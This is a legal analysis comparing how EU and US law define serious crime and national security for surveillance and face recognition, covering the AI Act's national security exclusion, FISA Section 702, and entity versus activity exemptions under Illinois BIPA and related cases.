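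A Belgian law of 2022 requires companies to store a broad set of records, partly to combat fraud. In a September 2026 opinion on the law, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, proposed extending the reasoning on IP addresses to all traffic and location data, according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). States could then require general storage again, if they kept the categories of data strictly separate and stored no more than strictly necessary. Szpunar would still reject the Belgian law, because it requires no real separation and lets companies decide in some circumstances what to keep and for how long. The judges had only begun deliberating, and his opinion does not bind them.

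### Air passengers and fingerprints

The legislature did define serious crime in a 2016 directive on air passenger data. Under the directive, airlines send booking details to national police units, which automatically compare them with databases and with criteria meant to pick out unknown suspects. An offence counts as serious if it is one of 26 listed kinds and carries a maximum sentence of at least three years, the same threshold as in Italy.

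In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but read it narrowly, requiring the offence to have an objective link to air travel. The Court also noted that because the sentence threshold refers to the maximum sentence rather than the minimum, it can include cases that a country's criminal law treats as ordinary crime. States must exclude such cases, even if they fit the directive's wording.

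The directive requires the software to use "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court held that this excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention and review. People could not effectively challenge a match if nobody could explain why the program had produced it. The Court also noted that in 2018 and 2019, officers who checked the automated matches discarded at least five out of every six. Mildebrath and González Vidal point to a similar condition in the 2020 judgment on phone and internet records, where the Court required "pre-established" models for automated analysis. Neither judgment bans machine learning altogether. A model that engineers train in advance, freeze and review might meet the requirement for pre-determined criteria, but someone would still have to be able to explain its matches.

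Bulgaria set hardly any threshold. Its police had to take fingerprints, photographs and DNA from everyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. A woman accused of taking part in a tax fraud group refused. In case C-205/21 (2023), the CJEU held that police may not collect such data systematically without checking that it is strictly necessary in each case. The category was too broad because it covered offences of any gravity. In a second judgment in November 2024, the Court added that the police must make this assessment themselves and cannot leave it to a judge.

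The Bulgarian case also matters for face recognition, because it interprets the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs police searches of recorded footage.

### Three offences and four tests

A legislature can set the threshold by maximum sentence, a list of offences, a judge's decision in each case, or a combination of these. Italian law shows how differently these methods work, because some quite different offences carry similar sentences.

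In Italy, simple theft, such as taking a phone from a colleague's desk, carries six months to three years in prison. Stalking carries one to six and a half years. An insult sent only to its target has not been a crime since 2016, but an insulting post about someone can count as aggravated defamation, which carries six months to three years or a fine. The table shows whether the police could get a suspect's full traffic and location data for each offence.

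| Method | Theft of a phone from a desk | Stalking | Insulting public post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of at least three years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum of at least four years | No | Yes | No |
| The passenger-data list | No | No | No |
| Judge decides each case | Probably not | Usually | Probably not |
| Three years, but the judge may refuse | Yes, unless the judge finds it manifestly minor | Yes | Yes, unless the judge finds it manifestly minor |

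A threshold based on sentence length is easy to apply, but it reproduces the oddities of the criminal code. Italy's Constitutional Court has said that judges should imprison people for defamation only in exceptionally grave cases, but the offence still carries a three-year maximum and so qualifies for access to phone records. Raising the threshold to four years would exclude a simple theft from a desk but not pickpocketing, which counts as aggravated theft and carries two to six years, however little the stolen phone is worth. Requiring a minimum sentence of one year instead would still cover stalking and would exclude simple theft and defamation, but pickpocketing would still qualify.

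Maximum sentences also change for reasons unrelated to surveillance. In 2013 Italy raised the maximum for stalking from four years to five, in the same reform that limited pre-trial detention in prison mostly to offences with maximum sentences of at least five years. A five-year threshold for access to phone records would immediately have covered stalking, without any debate about phone records.

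A list avoids this problem, but it omits any offence its drafters did not consider. The passenger-data list leaves out stalking, which is sensible for air travel, but copying that list into a law on phone records would leave many stalking victims without help. A list can also be so long that it excludes nothing. The Council of the EU notes that some governments want to use the catalogue in the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which includes every offence with a three-year maximum sentence.

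A judge can consider facts that a list of offences or a numerical threshold misses, such as whether a stalker has threatened to kill someone. But if the judge alone decides, police and suspects cannot predict the outcome, and a busy judge may approve requests without scrutiny. Estonia combines a fixed list with an assessment of proportionality in each case, according to Mildebrath and González Vidal. This is the safest method for intrusive data because both the legislature and the judge must consider the offence serious enough, though the list needs regular revision.

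### Online crimes with light sentences

Most member states want any new EU law to cover stalking, hate crime and other offences committed largely online, even where the sentences are moderate. They argue that nobody could investigate these crimes without the records. This argument is strong for an anonymous insult, where the only evidence may be an IP address.

An insult need not count as serious crime. The victim usually first needs the name behind the account, and since 2024 the police may obtain that for an ordinary offence if the provider stores the IP address properly. Classifying the insult as serious would also give the police access to a month of the author's movements, which they do not need.

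Some national rules are better targeted. Austria lowers its threshold to six months' imprisonment if the owner or user of a phone that sent or received the communication agrees to disclosure. This helps stalking victims, who can consent to a search for the person calling them. France sets a one-year threshold for crimes committed over communications networks. This rule is simpler but protects suspects less, because it doesn't require anyone's consent.

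There is little evidence on how many investigations depend on stored records. Police who took part in a 2020 study for the Commission could not give reliable figures for how many cases the records had decided. A study published in 2026, covering 11 member states from 2000 to 2019, found that crime fell a year or more after storage laws began. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that the effect seemed to come from deterrence, not from arrests. If so, the finding is of little help in deciding which offences should give police access to the records.

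The Commission had planned to finish an impact assessment in early 2026 and possibly propose a new law by the end of June. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), the results were still unpublished in July and at least one influential government had reservations. No proposal is known as of early December.

The governments that want a new law insist that the EU should not define serious crime. When the Commission asked in its consultation whether access should be limited to serious crime, the European lawyers' body CCBE (2025) replied that it could not answer because the EU has no definition. The CJEU accepts national definitions where the EU has not legislated. But if a new EU law ordered companies to store the records and again left each state to define "serious crime", it would repeat one of the faults for which the Court struck down the 2006 directive.

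## Judging a claim of national security

An authority that can't show a serious crime may be tempted to claim national security instead. The CJEU refused to treat serious crime as a matter of national security in the context of stored phone records. Authorities have a stronger incentive to make this claim under the AI Act, because a successful claim removes all the conditions on live face recognition and every other duty in the Act.

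### What "exclusively" leaves out

Paragraph 3 of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems only "where and in so far" as their purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security. Because of the words "in so far", a court can treat different uses of the same system differently. Under the Act's *Recital 24*, a vendor that sells a system for civilian or police work as well as for an excluded purpose must comply with the Act, but an intelligence service may still use that system for national security outside the Act. That use is also outside the Act if the system, such as software for shop cameras, was sold only to civilians.

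Suppose an army lends the police a face recognition system that it bought to guard a base. Under the recital, even temporary use for policing brings the system within the Act, and the police must then make sure that it complies. This may be nearly impossible, because the army's supplier never had to write the Act's technical documentation or check the training data. If the police use the system to match faces live in a public square, the ban in Article 5(1)(h) applies as well.

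The European Commission reads the national security exclusion as one that can also benefit a private contractor working for an intelligence service. Its guidelines take their definition of national security from the CJEU. That definition covers activities such as terrorism that are capable of "seriously destabilising" a country's fundamental structures. Road safety and the organisation of the courts fall outside it.

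Counter-terrorism is hard to classify because the Act also treats it as police work, and sets strict conditions on using live face recognition to prevent an attack. If all counter-terrorism counted as national security, those conditions would never apply. The better reading is that police who guard a Christmas market or build a case for prosecution are enforcing the law, even when the threat or the suspected crime is terrorism.

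Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that EU law defines national security in much the same terms as public security, which the Act does cover. The CJEU distinguishes threats to national security, by their nature, gravity and specific circumstances, from the general and permanent risk of serious disturbances to public security. A vendor can hardly apply that test when it puts a product on the market, since it doesn't know what threats its customers will face.

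### Which governments wanted it, and why

During the negotiations, the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed excluding military systems. It described public international law as the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force, in a passage quoted by ECNL (2022), a civil-society legal centre.

Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* analyses more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and concludes that France led the push for security carve-outs. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* lists Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria as supporters, and reports that Greece also sought exclusions. The campaign covered several exceptions, including some for ordinary policing, so a government on that list did not necessarily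 press for everything in Article 2(3).

Recital 24 keeps the Slovenian argument for military systems. Its reasons for national security are instead that the EU treaties leave the subject to the member states and that intelligence work has its own operational needs and national rules. The military argument is stronger because states have agreed detailed international rules on armed conflict but, apart from human rights law, almost none on how an intelligence service may search for faces at home.

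Investigate Europe warns that police with national security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations. The text doesn't allow that, since an ordinary march doesn't threaten a country's fundamental structures. The warning is more plausible as a prediction of what police will do, because they might never have to explain their concerns to anyone.

### The Council of Europe's clause

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. States need not apply it to activities "related to" the protection of their national security interests. This wording is broader than the AI Act's "exclusively for", and a government could use it to exempt a system that also has other uses.

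Unlike the AI Act, however, the convention requires national security activities to be consistent with international human rights law and to respect democratic institutions. Vogiatzoglou notes in Verfassungsblog that the explanatory report names the European Convention on Human Rights among the obligations that continue to apply. That treaty has no general exclusion for national security. Those obligations would bind the states anyway, so the condition mainly stops a government from presenting the exemption as permission to ignore them.

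### "Sole responsibility" and the Court's answer

The governments argue that EU law cannot regulate how a state protects itself, because the EU has only the powers that its members have given it. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility" of each member state.

In *Privacy International* (2020), Britain argued that EU law did not apply to measures taken to protect national security. British law let ministers order phone and internet companies to hand over communications data in bulk to the intelligence agencies, a practice that became public only in 2015. The CJEU accepted that states define their own security interests, but held that a security purpose alone does not make EU law inapplicable. EU law applied because the orders placed duties on private companies, whose handling of customer data it already governed. The court ruled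 that EU law prohibited general and indiscriminate transfer of this data to the agencies.

On the same day, the Court ruled partly for the governments in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case on French and Belgian data storage laws. A state may order companies to store everyone's traffic and location data if it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. When a state collects the data itself without placing any duty on a company, national law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply instead of the ePrivacy Directive.

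In practice, a government can extend the time limit by renewing its order. France ordered a year of general storage on this ground in October 2021 and renewed the order a year later. It also has a continuing reason to make such findings, because its Intelligence Act of 2015 gave the agencies broad powers to run algorithms over large sets of metadata, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. With each renewal, the limit depends more on the reviewing court noticing when a foreseeable threat has become a permanent risk.

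Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) contradicts these judgments because it exempts private firms as well as the state. This argument probably goes too far. In 2020 the Court was interpreting the scope of data-protection laws, and it contrasted them with an older directive whose security exclusion applied no matter who processed the data. The AI Act's exclusion resembles the older one because it applies "regardless of the type of entity", and a legislature may decide what its own statute covers.

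Her other point, that data-protection law still follows the Court's distinction, is stronger. A company that supplies facial data to an intelligence service remains bound by that law even where the AI Act does not apply. The Court also reads security derogations strictly and expects the state to prove that it needs them, as it did in the case over Poland's refusal to take in asylum seekers.

### "Relevant" and nearly every phone call

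American law has a longer record of limiting words being interpreted in secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI demand business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe that they were "relevant" to an authorised investigation, such as one into terrorism. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves such surveillance in secret, accepted that nearly all Americans' call records were relevant. The government argued that analysts needed the whole collection to find the few calls that led to terrorists.

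On that theory, every record is relevant, since any large enough collection might contain something useful. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, challenged the programme after Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders in 2013. It says the programme covered all the major phone companies and stayed secret for nearly a decade.

In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court held that Section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorised the government's bulk collection of phone records. The statute required records to be relevant to a particular investigation, not to counter-terrorism in general. The government argued that Congress had approved its broader reading by renewing Section 215 while the programme was running. The court rejected this argument because legislators cannot approve an interpretation that the public and many legislators have never seen. Within weeks, Congress required every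 request to name a specific search term, such as a person or an account.

### The company that refused

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel an "electronic communication service provider" to help it spy on foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. In 2022 one company refused, and the surveillance court agreed that it did not fit the definition. A review court upheld the ruling the next year. Both published opinions were heavily redacted, but press reports identified the company as a data centre.

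The review court left it to Congress to change the definition, which Congress did in April 2024. The new definition covers "any other service provider" with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with a few exceptions, such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the government can now compel a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

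This time the court followed the statute's wording, and elected legislators changed it in public. The kind of company they had in mind was classified, so they could not name it and wrote a definition far wider than needed to close the gap. The Justice Department promised to use the definition only for that kind of company, but the promise is not in the law, and a later administration could drop it. A bill before Congress would narrow the definition again.

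### Section 702 since June 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, and Congress has not renewed it. Congress had extended it by 45 days in the spring, but Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that members of both parties had defeated a further extension. Collection continues because the surveillance court approved it in March for another year, until 17 March 2027. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that such approvals stay in force until they expire. Companies must still obey existing directives, and they remain protected from lawsuits.

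After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. A president can thus restore, on their own authority, a power that the legislature has let expire.

Supporters want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrives. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if renewal waits until 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Ron Wyden, the Senate's most persistent critic of the programme, opposes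 renewal without major reforms. As of early December, no renewal had passed.

Members would vote without a public version of the court's latest ruling. That ruling, dated 17 March, concerns filters that pick out Americans' messages from the intercepted data. Agencies had used these filters without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires for a search. According to VPNLab's *Senators* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED and The New York Times, the court ruled that using such a filter is a search of Americans, so the usual limits apply and the agencies must rebuild the tools. The Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling.

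The law requires the government to publish significant FISA court opinions within 180 days. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the deadline passed on 13 September. Todd Blanche, now attorney general, had told senators in writing that he would meet it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had said only that officials were working hard on declassification. Senators can read the opinion in a secure room, and Wyden (2026) has circulated a classified letter about what he calls serious abuses, but voters can read neither document. The opinion was still unpublished on 4 December.

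### How a stretched reading survives

A government that interprets a law in secret does not have to convince outsiders that its reading is right. The Intercept's *ACLU Wants Secret Surveillance Laws Made Public* (2016) cites a Brennan Center study that found the US government was still withholding 25 to 30 significant surveillance court opinions and orders from 2003 to 2013. Four senators had asked the court in 2013 to at least write summaries. The ACLU later claimed a public right of access to the opinions, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Reason's *Secret Surveillance Warrants Remain Secret* describes the dissent by Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor.

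The government usually argues alone in the surveillance court. Since 2015 the judges have been able to appoint an outside lawyer when a case raises a new question, but that lawyer doesn't represent anyone under surveillance. The March ruling shows that judges can find against the government in such a setting, although they depend on the government for the facts.

People under surveillance seldom know enough to sue. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tried to challenge the National Security Agency's searches of internet traffic, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the government invoked state secrets. The Supreme Court let the dismissal stand in 2023, as Reason (2023) reported. The ACLU could sue over phone records only because the leaked order was addressed to its phone company. The data centre could object because it had received a directive, and Agron Hasbajrami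 because prosecutors had used Section 702 material against him. His case produced the first ruling that searching Section 702 data for an American's communications generally requires a warrant, according to Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. That ruling is under appeal.

The AI Act's exclusion could develop in the same way, because an intelligence service that relies on it need not tell any market authority.

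### The case for secrecy and breadth

Governments have serious arguments for conducting surveillance without individual court orders and for keeping some details secret. By 2008, many terrorists and other targets abroad were using American internet services (House Intelligence Committee, 2023). The older law could require an individual order to read a foreigner's email simply because it passed through a server in the United States. Section 702 now has about 350,000 targets, and no court could examine that many applications one by one. Publishing a list of the companies that must help would also let targets know which ones to avoid.

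Officials say that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and warn that delay endangers lives. *Section 702*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax return from the tax authority. The surveillance court has accepted this view four times. Himes's committee staff add that Congress made more than 50 reforms in 2024.

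These arguments justify having the power, but they do much less to justify a definition that covers companies the government says it will never approach, or a secret ruling on what counts as a search. The 60% figure measures how much the agencies use the programme, not what they would lose if they needed a warrant to search it for Americans. The lapse has not tested the officials' warnings, because collection has continued. Critics also have to account for cases in which the FBI searches for an American because foreign hackers are attacking that person. A warrant rule without an exception for emergencies or consent would delay the FBI's warning to the victim.

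### One face-matching system, two users

Suppose a vendor supplies the same face-matching system to a country's border agency and its intelligence service, and both use it to search the same database of travellers' photographs. The border agency wants to identify people who arrive without papers, and the intelligence service is looking for foreign spies.

| What happens | Does the AI Act apply? |
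|---|---|
| The vendor sells the system to both bodies | Yes, the vendor has a provider's duties |
| Border officers identify a traveller without papers | Yes, as a high-risk use |
| The service searches for a suspected spy | No |
| The service lets police use the system to find a smuggler | Yes, to the police use |
| The service buys a second system for its own work only | No |
| Border officers log in to that second system | Yes, and the agency must make it comply |

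The agency may argue that guarding the border is itself national security. That argument does not fit the CJEU's definition, because a traveller without papers does not threaten to destabilise the country. The agency also needs the exclusion less than it might claim, because the Act already gives migration authorities many exemptions of their own, which Statewatch's *EU’s secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report* criticises.

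Shared results are harder to classify. If the service finds a suspected spy and asks the border officers to stop him, the search was for national security and the officers only acted on a tip. If the system sends alerts from the service's watchlist to every passport desk all day, the officers are using its output for border control, and the agency should comply with the Act. An inspector would look at who receives the alerts, how often, and what the officers do next.

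A government might try to escape the rules by putting the contract in the service's name and letting border officers log in as guests. This fails under Recital 24 because the exclusion depends on how the system is used, not who owns it. The search log is therefore the best evidence of that use. If it shows 10,000 searches in a month, 9,940 by border officers and 60 by the service, and the system keeps the two sets of entries apart, an inspector can check the 9,940 without seeing the other 60. A service that declares the whole log secret because of its 60 searches claims far more than the exclusion allows.

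## Judging exemptions that depend on who uses the system

The AI Act's national security exclusion depends on how someone uses a system, regardless of who owns it. Many American laws instead exempt kinds of organisation, such as banks, universities or small firms. An *activity exemption* covers a particular use, such as checking a caller's voice before a bank transfer. An *entity exemption* applies to an organisation and usually covers everything it does, including activities unrelated to the reason the legislature exempted it.

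Suppose a legislature exempts banks from a face recognition law because a federal statute already protects bank customers. The exemption also covers the cameras that watch the bank's cleaners, whom the federal statute does not protect. And it gives any company that lends money a reason to argue that it is a bank, because its lending would then exempt everything else it does. If the law exempted lending instead of banks, the company would be exempt only for its lending.

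The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 contains both kinds. It requires private organisations to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of the face or hand, and to publish a schedule for deleting them. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026) puts the settlements from Meta, Google and TikTok alone at over $800 million. With so much money at stake, defendants have tried hard to fit within the exemptions.

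### A university as a financial institution

Section 25(c) of BIPA provides that the Act does not apply "in any manner to a financial institution" that is subject to Title V of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial customers' privacy.

Daniel Fee was a student at the Illinois Institute of Technology, a private university in Chicago. In autumn 2020 he took a course whose online exams used Respondus Monitor, software that checks a student's face through the webcam. He sued the university because it had not obtained his written consent. The university argued that it was a financial institution because it made and administered student loans.

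In *Daniel Fee v. Illinois Institute of Technology* (2022), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois accepted that a university could qualify as a financial institution. BIPA does not define the term, but it refers to the federal law, which covers any institution "the business of which is engaging in financial activities". Those activities include lending. Federal regulators had also refused in 2000 to exempt universities from their privacy rule, because many universities lent to consumers.

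Fee argued that the term meant only banks and similar firms, and that grocery stores and gas stations offering credit would otherwise be exempt too. The judge answered that the federal rules already exclude a shop that merely accepts credit cards or occasionally defers payment, and that the legislature could narrow the exemption if it was too wide. But the judge did not dismiss the case, because the university's participation in a federal student-aid programme did not prove that it regularly lent money.

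Four months later, in *Powell v. DePaul University* (2022), another judge of the same court dismissed a similar suit against DePaul because the university took part in the federal programme. At least five other courts had already exempted universities that lend, according to Law360's *Financial Industry Must Beware Rising BIPA Litigation Tide*.

The words "subject to Title V" were decisive because they led the judges to use the federal definition of a financial institution instead of the everyday one. That is a fair reading of the text, but it fits the exemption's likely purpose poorly. The judge in Fee's case thought the legislature had probably wanted to avoid regulating the same institutions twice or conflicting with federal law. The federal law protects information that people give to a financial institution as its customers, but Fee showed his face to the webcam to take an exam. An exemption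 for "information subject to Title V" would have exempted the university's loan files but left its use of the webcam under BIPA.

The definition of a financial institution has limits. Lopez and Hasan describe an earlier case in which a software company ran a fingerprint system for another firm's employees. The company argued that it was a financial institution, but it had called itself a "leader in the entertainment software industry", and the court refused to dismiss the claim against it.

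### The company that checks the caller's voice

In 2026 two federal appeals courts extended the same exemption to technology suppliers. Charles Schwab, a brokerage firm, used voice recognition from Nuance Communications to check that telephone callers were its customers. One caller, Norma Cisneros, could not sue Schwab under BIPA because Schwab is a financial institution, so she sued Nuance.

The opinion in Law.co's *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026) follows a chain of cross-references. BIPA takes its definition from the federal privacy law, which refers to a banking statute. That statute includes any activity that the Federal Reserve considers closely related to banking, and the Federal Reserve's list includes "authenticating the identity of persons conducting financial and nonfinancial transactions". Nuance was therefore exempt. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals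 court, had reached the same result in May for Pindrop, a voice-checking company used by the insurer John Hancock. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the Third Circuit also held that the claims failed because the alleged conduct had not occurred mainly in Illinois.

The word "nonfinancial" could extend this reasoning to many other companies, since one that checks faces at a concert door also authenticates people. The Seventh Circuit, which decided *Cisneros*, described Nuance as exempt only "to the extent that" it authenticates Schwab's customers in financial transactions. This effectively turns an entity exemption into an activity exemption. If courts applied the same limit to universities, DePaul would be exempt in its loan office but not in its exams. The statute's words "in any manner" make that limit hard to argue for, and Illinois courts, which have final authority over Illinois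 law, may read the exemption differently.

There is a good argument for letting banks check voices without written consent. Pindrop's *Good AI vs Bad AI* points out that a fraudster will never consent to being caught. The company has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is right that a consent rule can defeat a fraud check. The argument supports exempting fraud checks, whoever carries them out, but not everything else a bank or its supplier does with biometric data.

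### Medicine cabinets and time clocks

BIPA's health-care exclusion is defined by type of information, not type of institution. It exempts "information captured from a patient in a health care setting". It also exempts "information collected, used, or stored for health care treatment, payment, or operations" under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law.

Lucille Mosby and Yana Mazya, nurses at two Illinois hospitals, had to scan their fingerprints to open medicine cabinets. They said nobody had obtained their written consent. An appeals court agreed that BIPA protected them. It reasoned that HIPAA protects patients, so an employee's fingerprint could not be information "under" HIPAA. It added that the legislature had exempted banks and government contractors outright, but not hospitals.

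In *Mosby et al. v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital et al* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. The two halves of the exclusion are joined by "or", so they describe different things. "From a patient" refers to a source and "for health care treatment" to a purpose. A nurse's fingerprint that unlocks a patient's medicine serves that purpose, although it does not come from a patient.

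The court warned that it was not creating a "broad, categorical exclusion" for health workers. In August 2026, an appeals court relied on that warning to decide a case about a nursing home that scanned its employees' hands when they arrived and left. The home argued that the scans served health-care operations because it had to send payroll records to health regulators. The appeals court rejected this argument (Law.co's *Townsend v. Estates of Hyde Park*, 2026) because HIPAA counts only operations related to the functions that make an organisation a health-care provider. The officials who wrote the federal definition had expressly left out payroll. A hospital can therefore scan a nurse's finger at the medicine cabinet without written consent, but it needs consent for a scan at the time clock.

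The exclusion also failed, at least for now, for Gunnar Optiks, an online seller of glasses that it said relieved eye strain. The company scanned customers' faces to show them how the frames would look. A state court had already rejected its claim that these shoppers were patients in a health-care setting, according to Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*. The company then relied on the other half of the exclusion. In July 2026 the appeals court held in *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC* (FindLaw) that the scans seemed to be for appearance, although the glasses themselves might serve health. It sent the case back for evidence, which might still show that the scans helped prescription glasses fit.

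An activity exemption takes more work to apply, because someone has to find out what the data was for. DePaul won the case over its exam software without a trial. By contrast, Debra Townsend, the nurse who sued the nursing home, filed her case in October 2019, and almost seven years later the courts had settled only what the exclusion meant.

### "When working for" the government

The exemption for government contractors combines both approaches. Section 25(e) exempts a contractor of a state agency or local government "when working for that State agency or local unit of government".

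Cornerstone Services supports people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in Illinois. It received more than $23 million a year from the state's Department of Human Services, which made up between 60% and 73% of its revenue. Tiara Thomas, who worked there from 2020 to 2022, clocked in with a finger scan. She alleged that Cornerstone passed employees' fingerprint data to a payroll company without their consent.

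Cornerstone read "when" to mean that it was exempt for as long as it held a state contract. Under that reading, even a small government contract would have exempted a company from the entire Act. Thomas argued that the exemption covered only Cornerstone's work as a state contractor, and the appeals court largely agreed with her in April 2026. NoticeRegistry's *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services, LLC* (2026) holds that a contractor with private clients may still claim the exemption, but only for violations within the scope of its government work.

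An earlier case was easier because the company that ran Navy Pier, a Chicago attraction, existed only to run it in place of a local authority. In 2022, a court exempted the company's fingerprint time clock.

Cornerstone complained that the narrower reading was an "unworkable scheme" because the company would have to separate its employees by contract. The objection has some force, since a care worker might scan in once at the door, then help a state-funded resident in the morning and a private client in the afternoon. The court did not explain how to treat that scan, but its practical answer was that the company could ask for consent. Perkins Coie's *BIPA's Government Contractor Exemption* advises companies to assess each function separately instead of relying on their status as government contractors.

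The table applies these rulings to one device, a fingerprint clock that an employer introduces without written consent.

| Employer | Does BIPA apply to the clock? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse company | Yes | No exemption |
| Bank | No | Exempt "in any manner" |
| University that regularly lends to students | Probably not | Counts as a financial institution |
| Hospital | Yes | Timekeeping is not health care |
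| Company that works only for a local authority | Probably not | The clock serves the government work |
| State contractor, for staff who serve private clients | Yes | Outside the government contract |

The employees face the same risk in every row. A stolen fingerprint is no easier to replace if the employer also makes student loans.

### When the banned user asks someone else

Rules that depend on the user can also fail when a banned user asks somebody else for help. In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition, but the ban did not bind police forces in neighbouring towns.

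The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the city's ordinance and the department had not authorised them. The city imposed no consequences on the department, and the spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined any officers. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, a neighbouring force had given police the results of at least 13 searches.

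San Francisco's drafters had foreseen the problem. The ordinance also forbids departments to obtain information that comes from face recognition, unless they receive it without asking. The five requests therefore broke the rule rather than using a gap in it, although the wording could not ensure that anyone would act on the breaches.

It was easier to argue that the rule in New Orleans did not apply. The city banned face recognition in 2020, then relaxed the ban in 2022 so that police could search for specific suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send a still image to a state centre, where trained examiners checked any match, and the department had to report its searches to the city council.

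Meanwhile Project NOLA, a private non-profit founded by a former police officer, ran its own network of cameras, more than 200 of which could recognise faces. From early 2023 these cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist and sent alerts to officers' phones. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests, and that the police department's reports to the council included none of the cases the newspaper examined.

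The department's spokesman said it did not own, manage or rely on the network's AI. Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, had paused the alerts in April 2025 while the department checked whether they complied with the ordinance. The ownership argument is weak, because an officer who makes an arrest after an alert has used the result, no matter who paid for the camera. The arrangement also removed the protections the council had required, since no state examiner checked the match before the officer received the alert.

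The AI Act's ban on live face recognition also covers private bodies that act on behalf of the police, but it would be hard to show that a group was doing so if it chose the names itself and offered the alerts without being asked.

### Clearview and its foreign customers

A supplier may also claim that its customers' status means the law does not apply to it. Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of face images from the internet, including some of people in Britain, and lets its customers search them. In May 2022 Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined the company about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of British residents.

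Clearview appealed, saying it served only law-enforcement and national security bodies outside Britain, and their contractors. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal accepted that the service was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, which would normally bring a foreign company under British data-protection law. But the tribunal allowed the appeal because the law did not cover the activities of foreign governments, which Clearview's processing supported.

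If that was right, a company could collect photographs of a whole population's faces and stay outside the law by selling only to customers whose use was exempt. The British regulator could not protect the people in the photographs, and the foreign police forces searching for them would be unlikely to do so.

The Upper Tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025. The British rules derive from EU law, and the tribunal held that the exclusion Clearview relied on marks the boundary between the EU's powers and those of its member states. The exclusion does not give a private company immunity because it sells to foreign states. The tribunal also held that regulating Clearview would not mean judging those states' conduct, since the regulator had acted against the company's own processing. The ruling established that the regulator could act, but the Upper Tribunal did not decide whether the fine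 was justified and sent the rest of the appeal back to the First-tier Tribunal.

Nuance succeeded in *Cisneros* because federal rules listed the service that Nuance itself provided, not merely because its customer was exempt. Clearview could point to no such rule about its own activity, so the two results are consistent.

### Texas, Colorado and New York

American AI statutes still exempt organisations, though often with more conditions than BIPA's clause for financial institutions. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, restricts how a "governmental entity" may use AI to identify people from biometric data without their consent. Its definition of that term excludes public universities and hospital districts. Many Texas universities have their own police forces, so the restriction can bind a city officer but not a campus officer. The restriction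 applies only where gathering the images would infringe a right that the person already has under other law, which reduces the practical difference between the two.

The same Act exempts insurers more narrowly. They are exempt from its ban on intentional discrimination only when they provide insurance services and only if other laws on unfair discrimination apply to them. An insurer that used AI to choose its own employees could not rely on this exemption. Federally insured banks can satisfy the ban more easily, because the Act treats them as complying with it if they comply with banking law.

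In Texas's older biometric law, the exemption for financial institutions covers only the voiceprint data they hold. The law uses the same federal definition of a financial institution as Illinois, so a Texas university that lends money might claim the exemption for a telephone voice check, but not for a face scan in an exam.

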